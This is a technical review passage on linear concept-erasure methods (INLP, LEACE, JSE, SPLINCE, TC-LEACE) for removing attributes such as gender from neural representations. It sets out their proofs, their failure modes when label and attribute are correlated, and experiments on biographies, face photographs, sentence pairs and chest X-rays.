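The original classifier relied partly on gender, so it recognised 99.4% of male surgeons and 89.9% of female ones. After erasure, it recognised 62.3% of male surgeons and 99.8% of female ones. The TPR gap changed sign and became about four times as large. Accuracy would also fall on a test set with equal numbers in all four groups, from 94.7% to 81.0%, so correlated test data don't explain the drop.

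Erasure brought the classifier much closer to demographic parity. Before erasure, it predicted "surgeon" for 90% of men and 10% of women, a gap of 81 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Afterwards, the gap was 12 points. The classifier narrowed the gap by lowering men's scores for "surgeon", whatever their actual profession.

Gender also remains easy to read within each profession, even though a linear probe trained on surgeons and nurses together would not detect it. Among surgeons alone, s separates women from men with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.96, compared with 0.998 for the original gender entry. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so chance is 0.5.

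Erasure lowers accuracy more as the correlation grows. If W and Z agreed in 60% of cases, the classifier would still classify 94.2% of examples in the majority groups correctly after erasure. At 75% agreement this falls to 81.4%, and at 99% to 51.1%, barely better than chance. More data would not help, because these figures are already calculated from the exact value of δ.

### Why a probe uses evidence about the task

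As the previous section explained, probes pick up signals unrelated to the attribute, which is a reason to prefer the mean difference to a probe's weights. But a label correlated with the attribute affects both. It affects the mean difference because men and women have different jobs. One might hope that a probe would do better, at least if the gender entry had so little noise that it identified everyone's gender by itself, since the probe would then not need the profession entry.

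Kumar and colleagues prove that this hope is mistaken for max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. SVMs work this way, and logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training continues indefinitely. They make the conditions as easy as they can by assuming that the features caused by the attribute and those relevant to the task occupy separate entries, and that the attribute's own features separate its two values perfectly.

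A max-margin gender probe can use profession even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Suppose each person is represented by two entries, profession first and gender second, with a male surgeon at (0.5, 1), a female nurse at (−0.5, −1), a female surgeon at (0.5, −2) and a male nurse at (−0.5, 2). A probe that uses only the gender entry classifies all four correctly, and the points nearest its boundary, the male surgeon and the female nurse, are at a distance of 1. A probe with weights (1, 2) also classifies everyone correctly, but its nearest points are 1.12 from the boundary, so a max-margin probe has these weights.

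The general proof starts from a clean probe that uses only the attribute's features. It multiplies that probe's weights by a number α slightly below 1, then adds weight on task features to keep the total length of the weight vector the same. The added weight is proportional to √(1 − α²). With α = 0.99, the original weights shrink by 1%, but the new weight is 14% of the original length. When α is close enough to 1, the points nearest the decision boundary gain more distance from it than they lose. Points further away may lose some distance, but they started far enough away that this doesn't reduce the margin. So a probe that uses task features always has a larger margin than the clean one.

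The argument holds if the task features of the points nearest to the clean probe's boundary also separate the attribute's values, even if the rest of the dataset is uncorrelated. When the attribute occupies a single entry, a max-margin probe uses task features if and only if this condition holds.

The result also holds with the task and attribute swapped. Under the corresponding condition, a max-margin classifier of profession will use gender even if the evidence about profession is enough to classify every example correctly. The same mechanism therefore biases the classifier and makes the probe meant to repair it unreliable.

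### How projection mixes the two

Let u be the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, with u_W as its part on the task features and u_Z as its part on the attribute's features. Projecting it out changes the task features to

x_W′ = x_W − (u_W·x_W + u_Z·x_Z) u_W.

If both parts of u are nonzero, the new task features depend on the attribute. The same calculation for x_Z shows that the attribute's features now depend on the task.

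For the four people, the new profession entry is 0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂. The male surgeon and the female nurse both move to (0, 0), the female surgeon to (1.2, −0.6), and the male nurse to (−1.2, 0.6). Before the change, a classifier that used only the profession entry, and not gender, was right about all four. Now it cannot distinguish the male surgeon from the female nurse, and retraining cannot help because the two have identical representations.

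Kumar and colleagues draw three further conclusions about INLP, the method that removes one probe direction after another. First, later rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. Second, each round that removes a new direction shortens the representation vectors, so enough rounds can remove everything. Third, if a probe used only task features, INLP would delete those features and leave the attribute untouched. They consider this last case very unlikely, because the task features would have to predict the attribute perfectly and with a larger margin than any combination that includes the attribute's own features.

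### Tests on classifiers that never used the attribute

Real classifiers rarely satisfy all the assumptions of these proofs, so Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on three real datasets and one artificial one. For each dataset, they trained a clean classifier on examples with only one value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the label.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples for the clean classifier |
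|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "no" and "never" | Pairs without negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Tweets by authors labelled white |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text | Texts of one length |

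For the real datasets, the researchers used the language model RoBERTa as the encoder and fine-tuned it on each task. They then froze the encoder and the last layer and ran INLP with probes trained on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which label and attribute agree (0.5 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Since the classifiers did not use the attribute, a good removal method should have left their predictions unchanged.

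At every value of κ except 0.5, INLP reduced the clean classifier to random guessing on MultiNLI and to below 60% accuracy on the two Twitter datasets. When κ was 0.5, a probe for the attribute was right about 50% of the time on the clean classifier's representations, so they contained little sign of the attribute itself. At higher values, the probe's accuracy rose with κ because it was predicting the attribute from evidence about the task. INLP then removed that evidence, which is why the classifier's accuracy fell.

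On the artificial texts, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to 50% at every value of κ, including 0.5, where the attribute and the label are uncorrelated. Accuracy fell faster at higher values. Removing many directions from a small representation can therefore ruin accuracy even without a correlation, and these texts had representations of only 100 numbers.

Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy on the main task begins to fall can be too late. The artificial texts also allow a direct test, because a researcher can lengthen a text without changing whether it contains number words. With κ at 0.8, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round. By then, a classifier that had originally ignored length relied on it, and changing the length of a text changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

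Retraining the last layer after every round reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Kumar and colleagues still found accuracy losses of more than 20% on the artificial texts, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE when κ exceeded 0.8. At κ = 0.8 on the artificial texts, accuracy first fell at about the ninth round. At that point, changing the length still shifted the predicted probability by about 10 points.

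These results also undermine amnesic probing, a method for interpreting networks. It removes an attribute with INLP, and a drop in accuracy counts as evidence that the classifier was using the attribute. None of the classifiers here used the attribute, yet their accuracy dropped when it was removed, so amnesic probing would have given the wrong result for every one of them.

### Adversarial training has the same problem

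Kumar and colleagues prove that in adversarial training, the adversary can reach exactly the same accuracy on two encoders when only one of them is free of the attribute. Training can favour the other encoder because using the attribute gives it a larger margin on the main task.

In their experiments, adversarial training reduced MultiNLI classifiers' reliance on negation words without eliminating it. On the other three datasets, it did not significantly reduce reliance on the attribute. When they started from a clean classifier on MultiNLI or on the artificial texts, adversarial training made it rely on the attribute. They measured reliance mainly by comparing a classifier's accuracy on the minority groups with a clean classifier's accuracy on the same groups.

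The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at a level that depended on κ. This should happen even if removal is perfect. If the label and attribute agree in 80% of cases, an adversary that can predict the label correctly can predict the attribute with 80% accuracy. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show whether the attribute's own features are still there or the adversary is inferring the attribute only from the label. Requiring the adversary's accuracy to fall to 50% would force the encoder to discard information about the task.

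### How much weight the failures deserve

Ravfogel, who devised INLP with colleagues, has replied that such methods rely on correlations and do not identify causes. Ravfogel accepts that INLP's subspace can differ substantially from the true one, but says that the methods are effective in practice and that there are ways to test how robust the subspace is.

The reply applies better to the theorems than to the experiments. Kumar and colleagues created the correlations by resampling, and some were extreme, but they used an ordinary language model and real sentences and tweets. In its favour, INLP halved the gender gap in predicting professions from biographies, but each probe was trained on biographies from only one profession. Gender cannot be correlated with profession within a single profession, so training this way avoids much of the problem. This may explain much of the favourable result,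 which doesn't show that INLP is safe when probes are trained on all professions together.

In later work on the problem, Holstege, Ravfogel and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues among the studies suggesting that linear removal also takes out information the task needs.

Their experiments don't show whether a better method than INLP could avoid the damage. LEACE removes a single direction for a two-valued attribute, so it cannot degrade the representation over dozens of rounds. But in the worked example, linear guardedness itself hurt the majority groups, even with an exact δ and a single projection.

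### What the label reveals by itself

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats guardedness as a privacy problem. A hospital might share representations of X-rays so that others can train a diagnostic classifier, but want to hide which treatment each patient received. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess the treatment fairly well without seeing the representation. The researchers call this guess imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about the treatment among patients with the same diagnosis.

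Imputation has a simple limit. Let β be the difference in how common the label is in the two attribute groups:

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0),

with both variables now coded as 0 and 1. The best AUROC for the attribute that one can achieve from the label alone is ½ + |β|/2. In the worked example, 90% of men and 10% of women are surgeons, so β is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9.

No classifier can exceed this limit using a representation without conditional leakage, so an AUROC above it proves that there is leakage. Leakage can also be present when the AUROC is below the limit. In the worked example, s separates men from women within each profession with an AUROC of 0.96, but ranking everyone by s gives an AUROC of only 0.55 for gender, far below the limit of 0.9.

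The same distinction applies to the direction that LEACE removes. The covariance between representation and attribute is a sum of two parts, the average covariance within each label and the part that arises because the labels differ in both respects. In the worked example, with the original coding, this gives

(0.8, 1) = (0, 0.36) + (0.8, 0.64).

The within-label part, (0, 0.36), points along the gender entry. The other part, (0.8, 0.64), arises because the average surgeon is at (1, 0.8), the average nurse is at (−1, −0.8), and most surgeons are men. Someone who wanted to remove gender but keep profession would remove only the within-label direction. LEACE has to remove the direction of the two parts' sum because it doesn't use the task label.

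### Why both kinds of guardedness cannot hold

Ideally, a representation would be guarded both in the whole dataset and within each label. He and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the label and the attribute are correlated and the representation still carries a linear signal about the task.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider any linear score computed from the edited representation. Suppose that within each profession its mean is the same for men and women, with g₁ for surgeons and g₀ for nurses. Write π₁ for the share of men who are surgeons and π₀ for the share of women. Then

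- men's mean score = π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀
- women's mean score = π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀
- difference = (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀) = β(g₁ − g₀).

Guardedness in the whole dataset requires the difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same mean for surgeons and nurses. Under the convex losses used to define guardedness, no linear score can then predict profession better than a constant guess.

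Any useful linear score on a guarded representation must therefore treat men and women in the same profession differently. If surgeons score d points higher than nurses of the same gender, and β is positive, men must score βd points lower on average than women in the same profession. In the worked example, d is 2 and β is 0.8, so the average male surgeon scores 0.2, which is 1.6 points lower than the average female surgeon's 1.8.

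Stronger erasure has a similar limit. He and colleagues also consider a representation that is completely independent of the attribute, so that no classifier, linear or not, can predict the attribute from it. If the attribute and label are correlated, any score computed from that representation that is informative about the label must still depend on the attribute among examples with the same label, for at least one label.

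Even when the attribute and the label are uncorrelated, erasing the attribute across the whole dataset may not erase it within each label. Gender might show up along one direction among surgeons and a different one among nurses. LEACE removes only one direction, so it would leave some linear signal about gender in at least one of the professions.

### Leakage in photographs of faces

To see how much leakage remains in practice, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling or wearing lipstick. They chose 85 pairs of attributes and treated one member of each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. Across these pairs, the absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684. They took the representations from four widely used image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE).

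They fitted LEACE on one set of people, then trained new classifiers, called attackers, to predict the hidden attribute from the edited representations of a second set. They tested the attackers on people not used in either step. Some attackers also received the task label.

On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, linear attackers without the task label reached 0.538–0.554. The best attackers with the label, either logistic regression or a small neural network, reached 0.860–0.900 among people with the same label, depending on the encoder. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original within-label leakage, measured as AUROC minus 0.5.

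Most of that leakage has little to do with the impossibility proof. Neural networks did about as well without the task label, at 0.863–0.903, so they were mainly using nonlinear information, which LEACE isn't guaranteed to remove. Linear attackers given the label are a better test of the proof. With CLIP, they reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 on the most strongly correlated third of pairs. This matches the predicted pattern, but the effect is modest.

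The loss of accuracy on the task also followed the theory. Assume that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups, and let Δ be the distance between surgeons and nurses of the same gender, in standard deviations. When β is positive, the probability that a male surgeon scores higher than a female nurse after erasure is

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a female surgeon and a male nurse, 1 + β replaces 1 − β. In the worked example Δ is 3.12, so a male surgeon outranks a female nurse only 67% of the time.

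Across the 85 pairs, this approach explained 97–99% of the variation in how much LEACE reduced a linear classifier's ability to rank people who differed in both the label and the hidden attribute or, more generally, in the hidden attribute. It still explained 92–96% using only measurements made before erasure, so someone can estimate the loss before applying LEACE. The loss was small for most pairs because the correlations were weak. Even in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, where |β| averaged 0.226, this part of the loss was 0.031–0.039 in AUROC.

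### Leakage in chest X-rays

The correlation was much stronger in the 19,237 chest X-rays that He et al. analysed from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88%) also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one, so β was about 0.77.

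The table shows the results for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUROCs on new patients.

| Measurement | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, best attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Chest tube, best attacker within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Chest tube, linear attacker within each diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
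| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |

The edited representations would have passed two common checks. A linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5. The best attacker that wasn't given the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker comparing patients with the same diagnosis could detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771.

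The linear pneumothorax classifier failed in the same way as the surgeon classifier. Before erasure, it ranked patients with a treated pneumothorax above patients with neither the condition nor a tube 94.9% of the time, but afterwards only 61.4% of the time. For untreated patients, the figure fell much less, from 88.6% to 80.8%. Treated patients fit the correlation between chest tubes and pneumothorax, so guardedness forces their scores down. The neural network's ranking performance fell much less because it could use nonlinear information about the diagnosis, but LEACE's guarantee does not cover such networks.

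Part of the linear leakage came from applying LEACE to patients it was not fitted on. To isolate the rest, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same representations that they released, so that guardedness held exactly. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis then reached 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE, a variant that removes only within-label differences, lowered these figures to 0.502 and 0.483. Guardedness across the whole dataset therefore still leaves a linear trace within diagnoses, though here the trace was faint and far smaller than the loss of accuracy on the task.

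On the same dataset, an edit that used each patient's attribute made the attribute easier to detect. The edit, a published method for medical images, subtracts a shift that depends on whether the patient has a tube, much like the variant of LEACE that uses labels at run time. Within diagnoses, neural attackers scored 0.803–0.877 on the original representations of three encoders and 0.880–0.946 after the edit. The shift included the difference between diagnoses, so subtracting it moved patients with the same diagnosis apart according to whether they had a tube.

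These medical results come from one pair of attributes. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the estimates within the healthy group are uncertain. The researchers had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses. The large loss for linear classifiers is less doubtful because it appeared with all three encoders (0.169–0.176).

### Choosing what to remove

The proof leaves open what the removal should achieve. He and colleagues describe guardedness in the whole dataset as the linear counterpart of demographic parity, and guardedness within each label as the counterpart of equalized odds. A hospital that openly shares diagnoses gains little by hiding what they imply about treatment, so it should aim for guardedness within labels. An employer should do the same if it wants to recognise qualified men and women equally often and trusts the labels used to identify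 who is qualified.

Removal within labels preserves whatever the labels imply about the attribute, so it matters whether the labels can be trusted. If a company labels someone "qualified" because a biased manager once promoted them, part of the correlation between label and gender is bias. Guardedness in the whole dataset would suppress that part, but also any genuine difference between the groups, and the two can't be distinguished from the representation alone.

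## Removal methods that also protect the task

A method fitted only on gender labels cannot separate differences between men and women from differences between surgeons and nurses. Three newer methods also use task labels to compute the edit. Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE) estimates separate task and attribute directions and removes only the attribute direction. SPLINCE erases the attribute from the dataset as a whole but keeps the representation's covariance with the task label. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes only the differences between men and women in the same profession. All three need both labels for the examples they are fitted on, but neither label for new inputs.

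### JSE: two classifiers at right angles

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, train two logistic regressions at the same time, one to predict the attribute and one to predict the task label. They minimise the sum of the two losses,

Σ loss(Z, w_Z·x + b_Z) + loss(W, w_W·x + b_W), subject to w_Z·w_W = 0.

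The constraint makes the weight vectors of the gender and profession classifiers perpendicular. If the gender vector points partly along the direction that best predicts profession, the profession vector has to move away from that direction, which raises the profession classifier's loss.

In the previous section's worked example, one entry stores profession and the other stores gender. LEACE mixed the two entries, but JSE keeps them separate. Because the two tasks are equally hard and their axes are perpendicular, JSE's pair of classifiers learns the directions (1, 0) for profession and (0, 1) for gender. Removing (0, 1) leaves the profession entry unchanged, and a classifier trained on that entry is right 97.7% of the time in every group. After LEACE, the classifier was right only 62.3% of the time in the majority groups.

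In a real network, task and attribute may each occupy several directions, so the first gender direction may still contain some evidence about profession. JSE deals with this in a nested loop:

1. Fit the pair of classifiers.
2. If the task direction passes two tests, project it out of a temporary copy of the representations and fit a new pair on what remains. Repeat until a task direction fails.
3. Apply the corresponding tests to the latest attribute direction, which is now perpendicular to every task direction found. If it passes, remove it permanently.
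4. Put the task directions back and start again from step 1. Stop when an attribute direction fails.

The tests determine whether a direction belongs to the attribute or the task. An attribute direction has to predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common value does, and better than it predicts the task label. INLP uses only the first test, so it keeps removing directions that mostly carry information about the task. JSE compares the losses with a t-statistic that weights the four groups equally, because Holstege and colleagues found that this worked considerably better than weighting every example equally.

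JSE assumes that the task and attribute subspaces are perpendicular. On artificial data with a 75-degree angle between them, it removed a little of the task direction and left a little of the attribute direction, but it still did better than the other removal methods. Small samples also cause problems when the task and attribute are strongly correlated, because two perpendicular directions can then fit the training data well without matching the true ones.

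JSE does not provide linear guardedness. In the worked example, a probe can still predict gender from the profession entry with 88.2% accuracy, because most surgeons are men.

### JSE on photographs and sentences

To test the methods on real data, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then applied each removal method to the last layer's representations and trained a new linear classifier. The attribute to remove was the bird's background in Waterbirds, the celebrity's sex in CelebA (where the task was to predict hair colour), and the presence of two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence in MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy when label and attribute agreed in 90% of the training data but were uncorrelated in the test data.

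| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

When the label and attribute were uncorrelated in training too, the methods performed within two percentage points of each other on every dataset. JSE's advantage on the photographs therefore comes from how it handles the correlation. On Waterbirds, its performance barely fell as the correlation grew, while LEACE and RLACE ended up well below the classifier with no removal.

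Without removal, the Waterbirds classifier was 92–98% accurate on the majority groups and 73–77% accurate on the minority groups. As with the surgeons and nurses, LEACE reversed this gap, lowering accuracy to 61–79% on the majority groups and raising it to 91–95% on the minority groups. After JSE, accuracy was between 89% and 92% on all four groups.

On MultiNLI, JSE and LEACE had almost equal average accuracy (79.9% and 79.8%), but JSE was about four points less accurate in the worst group. JSE had removed too little, since its classifier still did better when the exclamation marks matched the usual label (88–94%) than when they did not (63–74%). LEACE had overcorrected, leaving its classifier with 68–69% accuracy in the majority groups and 90–92% in the minority groups. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the two concepts overlap in BERT's representation, in which case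 perpendicular subspaces would not separate them.

A test on a clean classifier fits this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so nothing in the fine-tuning data linked the marks to the label. They then fitted the removal methods on data that did contain the marks, as Kumar and colleagues had done with negation words. JSE was the only method that did not reduce the clean classifier's accuracy, and the other methods reduced it more as the correlation grew. JSE can thus preserve the accuracy of an unbiased model, but the MultiNLI results in the table show that it may remove too little bias from a biased one.

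Anyone with both labels for every example could also reweight the training data so that each group counts equally. Holstege and colleagues describe JSE as competitive with several such techniques and say its main benefit is control over what the classifier uses.

### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the label

JSE gives up linear guardedness. SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters called SPLICE in their first version, keeps it and adds a second requirement. Let τ be the mean representation of surgeons minus that of nurses. For a two-valued label, τ is proportional to the covariance between the representation and the label, just as δ is proportional to the covariance with gender. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P with

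Pδ = 0 and Pτ = τ,

and among all such matrices it selects the one that moves the points least. LEACE imposes only the first condition.

For a two-valued attribute and label, the solution looks much like LEACE:

x′ = x − [v·(x − μ) / (v·δ)] δ, with v = Σ⁻¹(δ − kτ).

LEACE uses Σ⁻¹δ in place of v. The constant k = (δ·Σ⁻¹τ)/(τ·Σ⁻¹τ) makes v perpendicular to τ, so the average surgeon and nurse representations move by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. The formula fails if δ and τ are parallel, because no map can both remove and preserve the same direction.

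In the worked example, SPLINCE leaves the average surgeon at (1, 0.8), while LEACE moves that point to (0.29, −0.09). Despite this difference, both methods collapse δ, so each representation retains only the single number s = x₁ − 0.8x₂. SPLINCE restores the distance between surgeons and nurses by dividing s by 0.36, which also magnifies the noise. The standard deviation of the noise in the profession entry rises from 0.5 to 1.78, and would reach 17.7 if profession and gender agreed in 99% of cases. A classifier retrained on either version makes the same predictions and is right for 62.3% of people in the majority groups.

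### Why retraining can cancel the advantage

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that this holds in general. If two projections have the same kernel, meaning they send the same vectors to zero, a linear last layer retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one.

The reason is short. Let A and B be the two projections. The part of x that B removes, x − Bx, lies in the kernel of B and therefore also in the kernel of A. So Ax = ABx, and for any weights θ,

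θ·Ax = (Aᵀθ)·Bx.

Classifiers applied after A and after B can compute the same set of scores, using different weights, so training leads them to the same best predictions.

For a two-valued attribute, LEACE, SPLINCE and Mean Projection all have the kernel δ, so how far each one moves the points makes no difference to a last layer that is retrained without a weight penalty. It can matter if the last layer stays frozen, because the weights cannot adapt to the new coordinates. It can also matter if training penalises large weights, because amplifying a signal that the projection has shrunk takes large weights, and the classifier may be unable to make full use of it. SPLINCE keeps the task signal at its original size, so it can have an advantage in both cases.

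The chest X-rays from the previous section offer an independent check. After applying either SPLINCE or LEACE, He and colleagues retrained linear classifiers with a penalty whose strength they tuned or fixed in advance. On new patients, the two methods' AUROCs differed by at most 0.003. Adding some regularisation therefore does not guarantee that SPLINCE will visibly outperform LEACE.

### SPLINCE on biographies and language models

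Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLINCE outperformed other methods when they used the biographies in *Bias in Bios* to predict whether a person was a professor. They also ran an experiment on detecting toxic text. They plotted the results of both experiments but gave no tables, so the size of any gain is hard to judge. When they predicted all 28 professions, SPLINCE had no clear advantage over LEACE.

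SPLINCE is better suited to language models, because engineers usually want to keep the output layer. In an experiment with Llama models, researchers tried to remove the gender stereotypes attached to professions while protecting factual information about gender. They estimated how strongly each affected the model's output using exponentiated regression coefficients, where 1 means no effect.

In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE reduced the exponentiated coefficient for stereotypes from 3.59 to 0.79, so the effect became much weaker and changed direction slightly. The factual coefficient rose from 15.71 to 24.27 with SPLINCE and fell to 12.14 with LEACE. On the logarithmic scale of the original regression, SPLINCE strengthened the factual effect by about 16% and LEACE weakened it by about 9%. SPLINCE clearly protected factual information better, though LEACE's loss was modest. Preserving the covariance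 does not keep the model's behaviour constant, because the output layer also responds to other changes in the representation.

### TC-LEACE: removing differences within each label

SPLINCE still has to satisfy guardedness across the whole dataset, and the previous section's proof shows that this is incompatible with guardedness within each profession if a linear task signal remains. He and colleagues therefore give up the first kind and enforce the second. Their formula is

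x′ = x − Σ^½ Q Σ^−½ (x − μ).

This formula differs from the one for LEACE only in Q, with the whitening matrix written as Σ^−½. LEACE computes the covariance between representation and gender once, over the whole dataset. TC-LEACE computes it separately among surgeons and among nurses, and Q projects onto the space that the two whitened covariances span. Gender may be represented differently in the two professions, so TC-LEACE can remove two dimensions where LEACE removes one. TC-LEACE moves the points the least of any affine map that makes the mean representations of men and women equal within each profession.

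TC-LEACE deliberately leaves some information about gender in the dataset as a whole. If ρ₁ is the share of surgeons who are men and ρ₀ the share of nurses who are men, then

Cov(x′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(x′, W).

Any entry that still separates surgeons from nurses on average therefore also separates men from women, to the extent that the two professions differ in their share of men. In the worked example, both within-profession covariances are (0, 0.36), so TC-LEACE keeps only the information in the profession entry. Like JSE, it produces a classifier that is 97.7% accurate in every group.

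### How much TC-LEACE recovered on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on the hospital X-rays from the previous section. The table shows AUROCs on new patients for the encoder RAD-DINO.

| Measurement | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, best attacker within each diagnosis | 0.771 | 0.767 |
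| Chest tube, linear attacker within each diagnosis | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube, best attacker without the diagnosis | 0.804 | 0.857 |

The linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original representations, so TC-LEACE reduced the loss in AUROC from 0.176 to 0.042, or by 76%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this didn't make the tube noticeably easier for the best attacker to detect. The last row shows a higher figure for TC-LEACE because an attacker who isn't given the diagnosis can infer it from the representation and then use it to guess the treatment. Auditors who looked only at this row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

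Some of the classifier's recovery came from evidence of the disease rather than from using the tube as a shortcut again, because performance also recovered on images without a tube. LEACE had lowered the probability of ranking an untreated pneumothorax above a healthy patient from 88.6% to 80.8%, and TC-LEACE raised it to 85.4%. The recovery was much larger for treated patients, from 61.4% to about 89%, but these figures cannot show how much of that came from the tube.

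TC-LEACE needs enough examples in every group. Only about 100 of the healthy patients used to fit the map had a tube, and TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from them. This probably explains why the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE among healthy patients (0.651 against 0.608) but not among patients with a pneumothorax. With two other encoders, TC-LEACE again recovered about three quarters of what the linear classifier had lost, but the best attacker's AUROC within diagnoses was 0.023–0.025 higher than after LEACE.

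The benefit was smaller for the 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of which are only weakly correlated. He and colleagues had planned to test whether TC-LEACE reduced the loss in ranking people who differ in both label and attribute. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the drop was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, TC-LEACE eliminated about two thirds of this loss. In the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes an extra direction.

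### Comparing the three methods

| Method | What it guarantees on the fitting data | What it gives up | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | Attribute directions perpendicular to the task directions it found | Guardedness of either kind | The classifier should stop using a spurious cue, and the two subspaces are close to perpendicular |
| SPLINCE | Guardedness in the whole dataset and unchanged covariance with the label | Guardedness within labels when label and attribute are correlated | The last layer will stay frozen |
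| TC-LEACE | Guardedness within each label | Guardedness in the whole dataset | Label and attribute are strongly correlated, and every group has enough examples |

TC-LEACE is the most promising of the three methods for a linear last layer that will be retrained on confounded data, if the aim is to treat people with the same label alike. It has a direct formula and does not assume that the subspaces are perpendicular. JSE has the strongest published results on images with spurious backgrounds, but it takes more computation, and its statistical tests can stop too early or too late. None of the three protects against nonlinear classifiers.

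TC-LEACE estimates one direction for each task label. With 28 professions, it could remove up to 28 directions, and it would need enough men and women in every profession to estimate them. He et al. tested it only with binary labels.

### When the label itself is biased

All three methods treat the task label as something worth protecting. If the label records a prejudiced decision, they may protect the prejudice too.

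Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and half of each group is skilled. A manager labels all 100 skilled men "qualified" but only 50 of the 100 skilled women, and labels everyone else "unqualified". A network represents each applicant with two entries, one for skill (1 or −1) and one for gender. Because the same share of men and women are skilled, LEACE removes only the gender entry. A classifier trained on what remains must give equally skilled men and women the same score, even though it learns from the manager's biased labels.

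TC-LEACE does much worse here. Among the applicants labelled "qualified", men and women differ only in the gender entry. But a third of the rejected women are skilled and none of the rejected men are, so rejected men and women also differ in the skill entry. To make men and women equal within both labels, TC-LEACE has to delete both entries, and nothing is left. In a larger representation, some other linear signal about the label might survive. By the covariance formula above, that signal would be higher on average for men, because the manager labelled 50% of the men and only 25% of the women "qualified".

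SPLINCE is less exposed to this problem because it still requires equal means for men and women. In this example, the difference between qualified and rejected applicants has a gender component only because of the manager's bias. SPLINCE preserves that component but fills the gender entry with a multiple of skill, so no score can depend on gender itself. However, it preserves the label's covariance with every entry, including any that reflects another prejudice, such as one against people who have worked part-time. JSE has a similar weakness because it protects the directions that best predict the manager's decisions.

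Before using the labels to decide what to keep, an employer could have independent assessors re-evaluate a sample of rejected men and women without seeing the manager's decisions. If the rejected women turn out to be more skilled than the rejected men, removing gender differences within each label will also remove evidence of skill.

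## Where to intervene and whether to retrain the classifier

An erasure method edits the representation, but the predictions also depend on the layers that follow. An engineer has to decide whether to edit the last representation or an earlier one, and whether to keep the existing last layer or train a new one on the edited representations. Either decision can change the result as much as the choice of method.

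### Keeping or refitting the last layer

An experiment in *LEACE* compares both options on BERT's representations of biographies, with a logistic regression that predicts one of 28 professions.

| Representation and classifier | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, original classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

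The middle row appears to use the original classifier, since the paper contrasts it with a "re-fitted" one, but the wording is ambiguous. With this classifier, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered 0.8 of the 2 percentage points of lost accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

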